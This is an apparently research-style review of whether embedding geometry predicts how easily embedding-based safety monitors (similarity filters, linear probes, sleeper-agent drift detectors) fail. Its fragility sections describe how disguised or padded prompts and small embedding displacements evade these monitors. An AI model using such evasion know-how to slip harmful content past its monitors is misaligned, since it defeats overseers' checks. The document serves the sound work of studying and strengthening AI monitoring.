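# Does embedding geometry predict how easily embedding-based safety monitors fail?

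## How embedding-based monitors decide and how they fail

An embedding-based safety monitor flags harmful text by its position in a vector space. A model called the encoder turns the text into an embedding, a vector of fixed length, and a rule then uses the vector to decide whether to flag the text. Developers use such monitors to catch harmful requests to large language models or harmful answers from them. The rule is usually simple, so how well the monitor separates harmful from safe text depends largely on how the encoder arranges texts in the space. Some encoders place all texts in a narrow region, and some keep harmful and safe texts further apart than others do. If such properties predicted which monitors will miss harmful text that someone has reworded or disguised, operators could use them to choose an encoder before anyone attacked the monitor.

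### Embeddings and their geometry

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state or activation. Pooling reduces these lists to one vector, most often by averaging them. In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, Kadadekar (2026) averaged the final hidden states from each of two Qwen2.5 language models and rescaled each result to length one. Other systems keep only the hidden state of the last token. The resulting embeddings commonly have several hundred to a few thousand dimensions.

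Suppose a text has two tokens with two-dimensional hidden states (2, 5) and (4, 3). The text's embedding is their average, (3, 4), which has a length, or norm, of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Suppose three other texts have the embeddings (4, 3), (5, 5) and (2, 2). The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which for (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25 = 0.96. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so it is 1 for (5, 5) and (2, 2), even though the first is two and a half times as long.

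The mean of the four embeddings is (3.5, 3.5). The covariance matrix describes the scatter around that mean. Each coordinate has a variance of 1.25, and the covariance between the two is 1.0. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the variance they account for. Here the first runs along the diagonal with a variance of 2.25 and the second runs across it with 0.25, so the first accounts for 90% of the variance. Every pair of these vectors has a cosine of at least 0.96, but after we subtract the mean, (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in opposite directions. Researchers call such uneven use of the space anisotropy, whether the vectors point in similar directions or most of their variance lies in a few dimensions.

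### Three decision rules

A similarity filter compares new text with stored examples. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes the usual procedure: embed known harmful prompts, store the vectors, embed each incoming prompt with the same encoder, and flag it if it lies close enough to a stored vector. With stored embeddings e₁, …, eₙ and a new embedding z, the score is the largest of the cosines cos(z, eᵢ), and the filter flags the text when that score reaches a threshold τ. The gateway software described in API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails* uses this rule. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a research system, instead bases its score on the three closest stored jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

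A filter can also replace the examples with their mean. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses this method on models that misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears. The detector averages the embeddings of safe responses into a centroid c, computes the drift 1 − cos(z, c) of each new response's embedding z, and flags responses whose drift is too many standard deviations above the safe average. According to Kadadekar, the rule is appealing because it is transparent, takes little compute, and appears to need labels from only one class, which helps when harmful examples are sensitive or expensive to collect. An operator who has examples of both classes can instead score a text by z · (μₕ − μₛ), its position along the line from the safe mean μₛ to the harmful mean μₕ.

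A linear classifier on frozen embeddings learns a direction, the weight vector w, and an offset b from labelled examples, while the encoder stays unchanged. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) tested seven small classifiers on 384-dimensional embeddings of unit length. Its logistic regression computes a probability of harm p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·z + b)), where z is the prompt's embedding, and blocks the prompt if p is at least a threshold τ, 0.25 by default. The points where p equals τ form a flat boundary, and a text's margin is its distance from that boundary. The paper's best classifier used decision trees on the same embeddings, so its boundary is not flat.

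A linear probe on the monitored model's activations uses the same algebra without a separate encoder. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) defines the basic version for Google's Gemini models. The probe takes the hidden states x₁, …, xₙ of a prompt's tokens at a middle layer, averages the scores w · xⱼ, adds an offset, converts the result to a probability, and flags the prompt if that probability exceeds a threshold. Averaging the scores gives the same number as scoring the average hidden state, so this probe is a linear classifier on an embedding pooled from the monitored model.

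*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built at Anthropic that scores each token as the model writes its answer. The probe combines activations from all layers. It also smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens, because a single outlier could otherwise block a harmless reply.

### Cost and current use

Operators like these monitors because they need little extra compute. The monitored model has already computed its activations, so a probe adds little beyond one dot product per token. Cunningham and colleagues report that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. A stand-alone encoder needs more compute than a probe but is still fast. In the quickest Reflex-Guard version, the encoder and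 classifier together took 37.6 milliseconds, of which the encoder took 35.3, and the mean for a whole request was 54.9 milliseconds. Ahmed and colleagues give 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, a language model that Meta trained to classify harmful text. With similarity filters, operators can also add a newly discovered attack to the database without retraining anything.

Companies already use embedding-based monitors. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. In Anthropic's system, a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. During a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Microsoft's Azure moderation service offers embedding search with a lightweight classifier to match new text to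 examples of an emerging problem. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit also uses embedding search, by default with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small general-purpose sentence encoder that was not trained for safety.

### Scores, thresholds and what AUC hides

A monitor gives each text a score, and an operator chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. The true positive rate is the share of harmful texts that the monitor flags at that threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of safe texts that it flags. Together, the two rates are the monitor's operating point. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds, so it doesn't depend on which one the operator chooses. It equals the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random safe one, and scoring at chance gives an AUC of 0.5.

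AUC weighs all parts of the ranking equally, but an operator cares about only a small part. For example, two imaginary monitors could both have an AUC of 0.95. In monitor A, 95% of harmful texts score above every safe text and the rest score below every safe text. In monitor B, 5% of safe texts score above every harmful text and the rest score below every harmful text. At a false positive rate of 1%, monitor A catches 95% of the harmful texts and monitor B catches none.

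Real monitors fall between these extremes, often well below the better one. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) trained linear probes on nine open language models and seven safety benchmarks. The best single-layer probe had an average AUC of 0.941, yet it caught 68.6% of harmful prompts at a 5% false positive rate, 56.4% at 3% and only 34.1% at 1%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a similar result for monitors of language-model agents. One monitor that combined activations with observable signals reached an AUC of 0.957 but caught 64% of the bad cases at a threshold certified for 5% false positives.

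Even a 1% false positive rate is lenient. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are harmful, it produces 999 false alarms, while a probe like Sim and Park's would catch 34 of the harmful prompts, so about one alarm in thirty would be right. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports detection at fixed false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% because harmless prompts dominate real traffic. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) cites work on privacy attacks that uses false positive rates below 0.1%. Production settings are similarly strict. Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers at a 0.1% refusal rate on a set of real user conversations, and Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds with a formula that weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A geometric property that predicts AUC may therefore predict little about how a monitor performs at the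 thresholds operators use.

### Four kinds of fragility

Fragility is how much a monitor's performance falls under a specified change. We distinguish four changes because a property of the vector space could matter for one but not another.

A text's embedding moves when its author happens to express the same intent in different words. In the vendor test in API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails*, similarity filters generally caught fewer texts as the wording moved further from the stored examples. API7 ran the filters on five commercial and open encoders, each with a threshold that refused at most 5% of harmless test requests. All five caught every near paraphrase of a stored example. They caught 53% to 93% of texts that expressed the same intent more freely, and four of the five caught only 13% to 40% of texts that pursued the same goal in unrelated words. Each figure is based on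 15 texts, so a single text shifts it by almost seven points, but the gap between close and distant rewording is far larger than that.

A shift in the data changes the whole population of texts a monitor receives. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts about cyberattacks and tested them on very long ones, in which a harmful request appeared alongside large amounts of program code. The mean-pooled linear probe missed 13.7% of the short attacks and 99.1% of the long ones, although nobody had optimised the long prompts against it. Averaging over a huge number of harmless tokens diluted the signal from the few harmful ones.

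Changing the encoder changes the vectors even when the texts stay the same. The mildest change is running the same model with a different batch size or numerical precision. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured this on probes for sentiment and spam, which are not safety tasks, and found that 0.076% of verdicts on prompts changed. Overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Lists of nearest neighbours were less stable than the probes, which suggests that similarity filters are more exposed to such noise. The most drastic change is swapping the encoder and keeping the old threshold. In API7's test, a threshold of 0.55 blocked no harmless requests with one encoder and 55% of them with another. Updating the monitored model while keeping its probe frozen is an intermediate case. *Operating-Point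 Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) measures the damage as the realised false positive rate divided by its target, so a value of 1 means the old threshold still gives the intended rate.

In deliberate evasion, an adversary looks for a rewording that moves the embedding across the boundary while the text stays harmful. The evasion rate is the share of these reworded texts that the monitor misses. Reflex-Guard's best classifier had an AUC of 0.990 on ordinary test data, yet at its default threshold of 0.25 it missed all 60 prompts from one family of disguised requests. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught them all. Ahmed and colleagues also report no false alarms among 2,000 safe prompts at the lower threshold, but that is hard to believe, because their precision at 0.25 implies roughly 120 false alarms on the same number of safe prompts, and lowering the threshold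 cannot remove any. Both distance and language limit the adversary. A tiny movement of the vector may cross the boundary even though no sentence produces it, so only reachable displacements count, meaning those that some actual change to the text can produce.

### What would count as prediction

A monitor that ranks unaltered texts badly will also miss many altered ones. A geometric measure that only tracks clean accuracy, meaning performance on unaltered test data, therefore gives an operator no new information. A useful predictor must add to what clean accuracy shows, and it must be measurable before any attack, from the encoder, the decision rule and ordinary data. Geometry predicts fragility if clean accuracy and a geometric measure together forecast the fall in detection under a stated change better than clean accuracy alone. The test must use monitors that played no part in fitting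 the forecasts.

Sim and Park's experiment shows how easily class separability can mislead as a predictor of monitor failure. Separability is the gap between the average scores of safe and harmful prompts, relative to the spread within each class. Sim and Park trained each rule on six benchmarks and tested it on a seventh. When the seventh was one of the three hardest, the separability of the trained linear boundary fell from 2.80 on its training benchmarks to 0.85 on the unseen one. For a rule based on distance to the class means, it fell only from 1.05 to 0.96. Part of the linear boundary's loss is probably overfitting, because the 2.80 was measured on the same data the boundary was fitted to. A fair predictor would use held-out data. The size of the fall is also not enough on its own, because the linear boundary's separability fell much further but ended only slightly below the other rule's.

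A geometric measure might predict which monitors are fragile even if geometry is not the reason they fail, because encoders also differ in size, training data and purpose. Such a measure would be enough for an operator choosing between encoders, but not for one hoping to repair a monitor by transforming its vectors. Much of the direct evidence on geometry comes from retrieval systems, which rank documents by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. These results apply most closely to similarity filters, which use nearly the same rule. They apply less to trained probes, which can give almost no weight to a direction that dominates every cosine similarity.

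## What anisotropy is, how it is measured and where it comes from

The two forms of anisotropy, a shared direction and concentrated variance, often occur together but need not. Researchers disagree about whether anisotropy is harmful partly because they measure it in different ways.

### Average cosine similarity

The most common measure is the average cosine similarity of N random pairs of embeddings (xᵢ, yᵢ), A = (1/N) Σ cos(xᵢ, yᵢ). If the embeddings point in all directions equally often, A is 0, and if they all point the same way, A is 1. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the hidden states of language models this way, and many later papers did the same.

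The average cosine also determines the total variance of embeddings of length one. Let u and v be two such embeddings, drawn independently from the same collection, and let m be the collection's mean. Because the draws are independent, E[cos(u, v)] = E[u · v] = E[u] · E[v] = ‖m‖², so the average cosine equals the squared length of the mean. The total variance is the expected squared distance from the mean, E‖u − m‖² = E‖u‖² − ‖m‖² = 1 − ‖m‖², which is one minus the average cosine. If the average cosine is 0.8, the total variance is only 0.2, and this includes all the variation that distinguishes one text from another, such as topic, language and harmfulness.

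That is not necessarily a handicap. If each unit-length embedding is written as the mean plus a deviation, with u = m + a and v = m + b, then cos(u, v) = ‖m‖² + m·a + m·b + a·b. The term ‖m‖² is the same for every pair, so it raises all the cosines without changing their order. A similarity filter can compensate with a higher threshold, and a linear probe can compensate with its offset. But that threshold may not suit another encoder, as API7's test showed. How well a monitor can rank texts depends on how the remaining variance is arranged, which the average cosine does not measure.

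### IsoScore and effective rank

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, objected that average cosine similarity depends on where the cloud of embeddings lies, while isotropy in the mathematical sense concerns only its shape. A distribution is isotropic when its covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity matrix, so that the variance is equal in every direction. Their IsoScore uses the covariance alone. The four two-dimensional embeddings from the previous section, (3, 4), (4, 3), (5, 5) and (2, 2), show how it works with n = 2 dimensions:

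1. Rotate the data onto the principal components and list the variances: λ = (2.25, 0.25).
2. Rescale this list so that its length is √n, which gives (1.41, 0.16).
3. Measure its distance from (1, 1), the list that an isotropic cloud would give, and divide by the largest possible distance, √(2(n − √n)) = 1.08. The result is the isotropy defect, δ = 0.94/1.08 = 0.865.
4. Convert the defect into a number of evenly used dimensions, k = (n − δ²(n − √n))²/n = 1.22.
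5. Stretch the scale to run from 0 to 1: IsoScore = (k − 1)/(n − 1) = 0.22.

Expanding the squared distance in step 3 reduces k to (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which is the participation ratio, a common definition of effective rank. For the four embeddings it is 2.5²/(2.25² + 0.25²) = 1.22, as before. (Another common definition, the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares, gives 1.38.) IsoScore is therefore the effective rank of the covariance matrix, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In nine dimensions, a cloud with equal variance in five of them and none in the other four scores exactly 0.5. A low score can be misleading in large spaces, because an IsoScore of 0.05 in 768 dimensions still corresponds to an effective rank of about 39.

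Average cosine similarity and IsoScore can give opposite results on the same data. Suppose a round cloud of embeddings in 100 dimensions has a variance of 1 in every direction and its centre is at a distance of 100 from the origin. The squared length of the mean is 10,000 and the total variance is 100, so the average cosine is about 10,000/10,100 = 0.99. The embeddings are almost maximally anisotropic by average cosine, yet their IsoScore is 1. Moving the cloud's centre to the origin lowers the average cosine to 0 and leaves the IsoScore at 1. Conversely, embeddings along a single line through the origin, half on each side, have an average cosine of 0 and an IsoScore of 0.

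Real embeddings can lie that far off centre. Rudman and colleagues found values from −32 to 198 in the mean vector of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They concluded that average cosine similarity does not measure isotropy at all. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026), a study of retrieval models, takes the milder view that it measures a different property. The paper reports average cosine as "angular uniformity" and IsoScore as "variance uniformity".

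*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) used a cruder measure, the share of total variance in the coordinate that varies most. It is quick to compute, but it depends on the coordinate axes. In the four-embedding example, 90% of the variance lies along the diagonal, yet each coordinate holds exactly half. IsoScore does not change when the data are rotated, so it detects concentration in any direction.

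### Hubness and class separability

Both of these measures describe the cloud as a whole, while hubness describes neighbourhoods within it. For each embedding x, let Nₖ(x) be the number of other embeddings that have x among their k nearest neighbours. The average of Nₖ is always k, but the counts can be very uneven. Hubness is usually measured by their skewness, E[(Nₖ − k)³]/σ³, where σ is the standard deviation of the counts. Suppose one of five texts is the nearest neighbour of the other four. The counts for k = 1 are then 4, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their skewness is 1.29, while a symmetric spread of counts would have a skewness of 0. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-bert Semantic Spaces* (2023) reports that in embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a family of encoders trained for sentence similarity, a few texts were neighbours of many others and most were neighbours of few or none.

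A shared mean can contribute to hubness. In the expansion of cos(u, v) above, the term m·b is largest for texts whose embeddings lie closest to the mean direction, so these texts are somewhat similar to all others. If a similarity filter stores a harmful example of this kind, that example will probably cause many false alarms. A stored example that is not among the nearest neighbours of any other text would match almost nothing except close copies of itself.

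Measuring class separability requires labels. A common measure is the Fisher ratio. If harmful scores along one direction have mean μₕ and variance σₕ², and safe scores have mean μₛ and variance σₛ², the ratio is J = (μₕ − μₛ)²/(σₕ² + σₛ²). In many dimensions, the largest ratio along any direction is Δᵀ(Σₕ + Σₛ)⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the difference between the class means and Σₕ and Σₛ are the two covariance matrices. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed, the AUC is Φ(√J), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a ratio of 1 means an AUC of 0.84 and a ratio of 4 means 0.98. Separability overlaps so heavily with clean accuracy as a predictor because, under that assumption, each can be calculated from the other.

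The silhouette score uses distances instead. For each embedding, let c be its average distance to other members of its own class and s its average distance to the nearest other class. Its silhouette is (s − c)/max(s, c), which is close to 1 for tight, well-separated classes and close to 0 when they overlap. For example, an embedding with c = 2 and s = 5 scores 0.6.

These two measures can also disagree, which matters when choosing between decision rules. Suppose the means of safe and harmful texts differ by 2 along one axis, where each class has a standard deviation of 0.5, while both classes vary along a second axis with a standard deviation of 10. The best Fisher ratio is 4/(0.25 + 0.25) = 8, which gives an AUC of 0.998, but the average silhouette is close to 0 because the second axis dominates the distances. A linear probe can ignore that axis, unlike a filter based on distances to stored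 examples. The best Fisher ratio also stays the same under any invertible linear transformation, which can change the average cosine and the IsoScore almost arbitrarily.

### Where anisotropy comes from

Mu and Viswanath observed in 2018 that older word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, have a common mean and a few dominant directions that encode word frequency more than meaning. Ethayarajh then examined three models that compute a new vector for each word in context: GPT-2, Google's BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, and an earlier model called ELMo. Using words from sentences in standard similarity benchmarks, Ethayarajh found that the average cosine between random words was clearly positive in every layer above the input. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and then rose to almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh described the vectors as occupying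 a narrow cone and suggested that anisotropy is inherent in, or at least a by-product of, putting words in context.

In the same year, Gao, He and colleagues proposed a mechanism in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (2019). It acts on the model's vocabulary table, which holds one vector w for each word. To predict a word, the model computes a hidden state h and gives each word a probability proportional to exp(h · w). Each training step moves the correct word's vector towards h and all other words' vectors away from it. A rare word is almost never the correct one, so nearly all of its updates point away from the hidden states. If the hidden states lie mostly on one side of the origin, the vectors of rare words all move in much the same direction. Most words are rare; in the paper's translation data, more than 90% of words had a frequency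 below 1 in 10,000.

The paper also states that a direction with a negative dot product with every hidden state exists if and only if the convex hull of the hidden states (the smallest convex region containing them) excludes the origin. The best vector for a word that never appears then lies infinitely far along such a direction. Gao and colleagues added a penalty on the average cosine between word vectors, which improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.0 points on one benchmark and translation quality by about one point on the standard BLEU scale. Zhang and colleagues later proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that the degeneration can still occur under certain conditions despite the penalty.

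According to *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024), Biś and colleagues connected the two findings in 2021. In their account, repeated updates to rare words make all the representations drift in one shared direction, and subtracting the mean leaves a nearly isotropic space. This holds when isotropy is measured by average cosine similarity, but subtracting the mean would not have changed IsoScore, which doesn't depend on the mean.

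The drift is very uneven across coordinates. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the average cosine of 500,000 random token pairs into one contribution per dimension, the average of uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖). In layer 11 of BERT, one of the 768 dimensions contributed 88% of an average cosine of 0.51. In the corresponding layer of XLNet, another language model, one dimension contributed 99.6% of an average of 0.98. Timkey and van Schijndel concluded that the cone comes mostly from one to five "rogue" dimensions rather than from the whole space.

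Timkey and van Schijndel also separated two effects that the average cosine combines. A dimension with a large but nearly constant value raises every cosine by about the same amount and has little effect on which pairs look most similar, whereas a dimension whose value varies a lot can largely determine which pairs do. To distinguish these cases, they removed the top dimension and measured how well the new cosines explained the original ones. In layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained only 5% of the variance, so one dimension had largely determined which tokens looked alike. In the last layer of GPT-2, they still explained 82%, and removing three dimensions reduced this to 23%. The dimensions that dominated the cosines were not the ones that mattered most for the models' predictions.

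Rare words cannot fully explain anisotropy. Using average cosine similarity, Godey and colleagues found significant anisotropy in at least one layer of every character-based and byte-based model they tested, even though these models have no long tail of rare vocabulary items. In their tests of speech models, every layer had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2. Their results for image models were mixed.

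Godey and colleagues traced the effect to self-attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens in a Transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models). The model computes a query vector and a key vector for each token, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how strongly the first token attends to the second. Focused attention requires some large dot products, which queries and keys can produce by drifting along a common line. They followed one BERT model through training and saw this drift appear as its attention became more focused. They also added a shared vector to all the inputs of an untrained Transformer layer. As they made that vector longer, attention became more concentrated, and the outputs were always slightly more similar to each other than the inputs were.

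These results don't fully support the word "inherent" in the paper's title. Two of its image Transformers had low average cosines, and the length of the mean vector didn't track the average cosine in every model. The training history comes from a single model, so it shows that drift and focused attention develop together but not that one requires the other. Rare-word updates explain much of the crowding in vocabulary tables, and attention probably contributes to crowding in hidden states, but neither explanation yet predicts how anisotropic a particular model will be. Anisotropy varies widely among current models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports a diagnostic on the embedding spaces of six recent large language models in which OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B had about 60 times the anisotropy of the next most anisotropic model.

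### Why contrastive training changes the picture

Most of these measurements concern raw hidden states, but many monitors use encoders trained specifically to produce embeddings, and this training affects the embedding space differently from language modelling. A language model scores each possible next word by h · w, the dot product of the hidden state h and the word's output vector w. If all hidden states share a component m, then m · w adds the same amount to a given word's score in every context, which gives the model an easy way to make frequent words more probable. The language-modelling objective does not penalise a high cosine between the hidden states of unrelated texts.

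Contrastive training optimizes cosines directly, using pairs of texts with related meanings. For a text with embedding z, a partner with embedding z⁺ and unrelated texts with embeddings zⱼ, the loss is −log[exp(cos(z, z⁺)/t) / (exp(cos(z, z⁺)/t) + Σⱼ exp(cos(z, zⱼ)/t))]. The temperature t sets how strongly differences in cosine affect the loss, which falls when partners move together and unrelated texts move apart. Adding the same constant to every cosine doesn't change the loss, but no cosine can exceed 1, so when the average is high, the cosines of partners can't be much higher than those of unrelated texts.

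How far an encoder must spread its embeddings depends on the temperature, t. Suppose that partners have a cosine of 1 and 1,000 unrelated texts all have a cosine of A. The loss is then log(1 + 1000·exp(−(1 − A)/t)). At t = 0.05, the loss is about 3.0 when A is 0.8 and almost zero when A is 0, so training strongly favors spreading the embeddings. At t = 0.01, the loss is already almost zero when A is 0.8. An encoder trained at a low temperature can therefore separate texts well and still have a high average cosine.

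Parupudi measured nineteen encoders and counted an encoder as crowded when one coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance. Nine of the ten contrastively trained encoders were well spread, and eight of the nine plain language models were crowded. The exceptions were E5-Mistral, which was contrastively trained but crowded, and multilingual BERT, a plain language model that was well spread. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) describes multilingual BERT's space as highly anisotropic, but it also found none of the dominant dimensions that English BERT has. Parupudi's rule detects only anisotropy that comes from such dimensions, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

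The type of contrastive training also affects anisotropy. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) compared versions of Meta's Llama models whose attention runs in both directions. Unsupervised contrastive training, which needs no labelled pairs, lowered the average similarity between random words, while supervised contrastive training raised it. The paper measured vectors of single words, so pooled text embeddings may behave differently.

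Embedding-based monitors use both well-spread and crowded spaces. The default encoder in NVIDIA's toolkit, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is in Parupudi's well-spread group. Kadadekar's safety experiments averaged hidden states from Qwen2.5 models, and both Qwen2.5 models that Parupudi tested had crowded spaces.

### Whether anisotropy harms ordinary performance

*On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) attributes BERT's poor results on sentence similarity to an anisotropic embedding space shaped by word frequency. Rare words in BERT's vocabulary table lie far from their neighbours, which leaves "holes" where position has little meaning. A sentence embedding made by averaging can land in one of these holes.

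*PromptBERT* (2022) disputes this. Averaging the vectors from BERT's vocabulary table gave better sentence similarity results than averaging the outputs of its last layer, and the drop in performance did not track the difference in average cosine. The paper instead attributes the poor results to biases in the token vectors, such as their dependence on word frequency. Fuster Baggetto and Fresno reached a similar conclusion in the same year, tracing BERT's weakness to tokens that carry information unrelated to meaning, such as punctuation and capital letters. Both sides of the dispute cite word frequency, but they disagree about whether the crowding causes the poor similarity scores or is only another symptom of the same bias.

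Whether isotropy helps also depends on the task. In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus and Attieh (2024) reviewed the conflicting results and found that most of the benefits came from tasks that rank texts by degree, such as sentence similarity, cross-lingual matching and retrieval. Clustering and classification often worked as well or better in anisotropic spaces. For instance, Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) found that highly anisotropic representations clustered well. Mickus and Attieh argue that this has to happen because a good classifier pulls the members of each class together, which concentrates the variance in the directions between classes, while isotropy requires variance spread across all directions.

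Four tests of the argument involved adjusting embeddings directly to fit a linear classifier, two of them with embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6-v2. As the classifier improved, silhouette scores rose and IsoScore fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. All the measurements used the data the classifier was fitted to, so they show what training does to a space but not how well the result generalises.

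Their general claim, that a cloud cannot be isotropic and contain well-defined clusters, is too strong. Four tight clusters at the corners of a square have equal variance in both directions, so their IsoScore is 1. With only two classes, collapsing each to a point puts all the variance on one line, but a monitor can separate two classes without that collapse. If two equally common classes in 384 dimensions each have a variance of 1 in every direction and their means lie 4 apart, a linear rule separates them with an AUC of 0.998, and the IsoScore of the whole cloud is still 0.96. A low IsoScore is therefore neither necessary for good classification nor a sign of bad classification.

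The most recent measurements suggest that concentrated variance causes the problem in tasks that rank by cosine. Parupudi compared nineteen ways of scoring similarity on seven datasets of sentence pairs, judging each by its rank correlation with the correct labels. The best alternative beat cosine by an average of 0.001 on well-spread encoders and 0.055 on crowded ones. On crowded encoders, the best measures were those that stop a few large coordinates from dominating, such as comparing the rank order of the coordinates. The gain tended to be larger for encoders with a greater share of their variance in the largest coordinate (rank correlation 0.86). Model size did not explain the difference, since two encoders with about seven billion parameters gained 0.067 and 0.004. Removing the dominant directions eliminated most of cosine's loss on crowded encoders and changed little on the others,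 though removing a direction also removes any other information in it.

A high average cosine by itself looks much less harmful. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small retrieval model, Qwen3-0.6B, with and without a penalty on similar embeddings. On a set of financial questions, the penalty cut the average cosine from 0.801 to 0.139. By the identity above, this raised the total variance of the normalised embeddings from about 0.2 to 0.86. Retrieval quality was 35.5 out of 100 both with and without the penalty.

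## What theory says about geometry and robustness

A monitor can rank unaltered texts well even if many harmful texts lie just inside its boundary, where a small movement of the embedding would make the monitor miss them. Researchers have studied how small that movement can be, mainly to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Most of this theory and nearly all of its experiments concern image classifiers, not retrieval models or safety monitors. The algebra for linear rules applies unchanged to monitors, but the assumptions about the data and the adversary often don't.

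### The margin of a linear monitor

A linear monitor flags a text with embedding z when its score s = w·z + b is positive, where the offset b includes the threshold. A displacement r moves z to the boundary when w·(z + r) + b = 0, which means w·r = −s. Since |w·r| can't exceed ‖w‖‖r‖, the displacement must be at least |s|/‖w‖ long. The displacement r = −s·w/‖w‖², which is parallel to w, has exactly this length, so the margin (the distance from z to the boundary) is |s|/‖w‖. With w = (3, 4), b = −10 and z = (2, 3), the score is 8 and the margin is 8/5 = 1.6. Doubling w and b would double the score but leave the margin unchanged, so we can't tell from raw scores alone which of two monitors has texts closer to its boundary.

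A similarity filter with one stored example e is also linear if all embeddings have length one. Its score is e·z − τ, and because the weight vector e has length one, the margin is the cosine minus the threshold. If a text's cosine is 0.83 and the threshold is 0.75, the margin is 0.08. The embedding has to move about 0.13 to reach the threshold, because it must still have length one afterward. With several stored examples, to evade the filter a text must fall below the threshold for all of them.

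The distance between the class means limits a linear classifier's average margin. Let Δ be the harmful mean minus the safe mean, and let w be the classifier's weight vector. The average signed distance of harmful texts from the boundary (positive on the flagged side) plus that of safe texts (positive on the other side) equals w·Δ/‖w‖, which is at most ‖Δ‖. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves the corresponding result that a linear classifier with no errors has an average margin of at most ‖Δ‖/2.

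The average cosine similarity, A, limits the average margin. If the embeddings have length one and the classes are equally common, the difference between the class means, Δ, accounts for ‖Δ‖²/4 of the total variance, which is 1 − A. So ‖Δ‖/2, and with it the average margin, is at most √(1 − A). That limit is 0.45 when A is 0.8 and 0.93 when A is 0.14. But rewording a text probably also moves its embedding less when A is high. If margins and movements shrink by the same factor, the monitor is no easier to evade.

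### Random noise and worst-case displacement

The margin is the distance to the boundary in the worst possible direction. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares this with the distance in a random direction. Moving z a distance t along a random unit vector v changes the score by t(w·v). The squares of v's d components add up to 1, so each square is 1/d on average, and w·v typically has a size of about ‖w‖/√d. Reaching the boundary in a random direction therefore takes about √d times the margin, or about 20 times in 384 dimensions and 64 times in 4,096.

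Fawzi and colleagues' theorem also covers an adversary who can choose the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions. To cross the boundary, this adversary must move the input about √(d/m) times the margin, where d is the dimension of the full space. If the subspace has 1% as many dimensions as the full space, that is ten times the margin, however large d is. The result holds for flat boundaries, and approximately for curved ones if the curvature is small enough relative to the margin. In tests on four image networks, the measured movement averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted movement, even when m was a hundredth of d.

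A monitor can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still be easy to evade. Khatri's finding that numerical noise changed very few probe verdicts is consistent with this, although that noise was also very small. Such a test does not show that the probes could withstand an adversary.

### Why the most accurate rule can have small margins

The √d factor depends on the number of dimensions, not on how the data are spread over them. To see how the spread matters, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, analysed a model with two equally common classes. Each class is a Gaussian cloud with covariance Σ, and their means are μ and −μ. The logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods at a point x is

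−½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) + ½(x + μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x + μ) = 2xᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

The most accurate rule therefore classifies x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Since the means differ by Δ = 2μ, the rule's weight vector is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ, the inverse covariance times the difference of means. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the weight on coordinate i is proportional to Δᵢ/σᵢ², so a coordinate in which the classes differ only slightly can get a very large weight if its variance is small enough.

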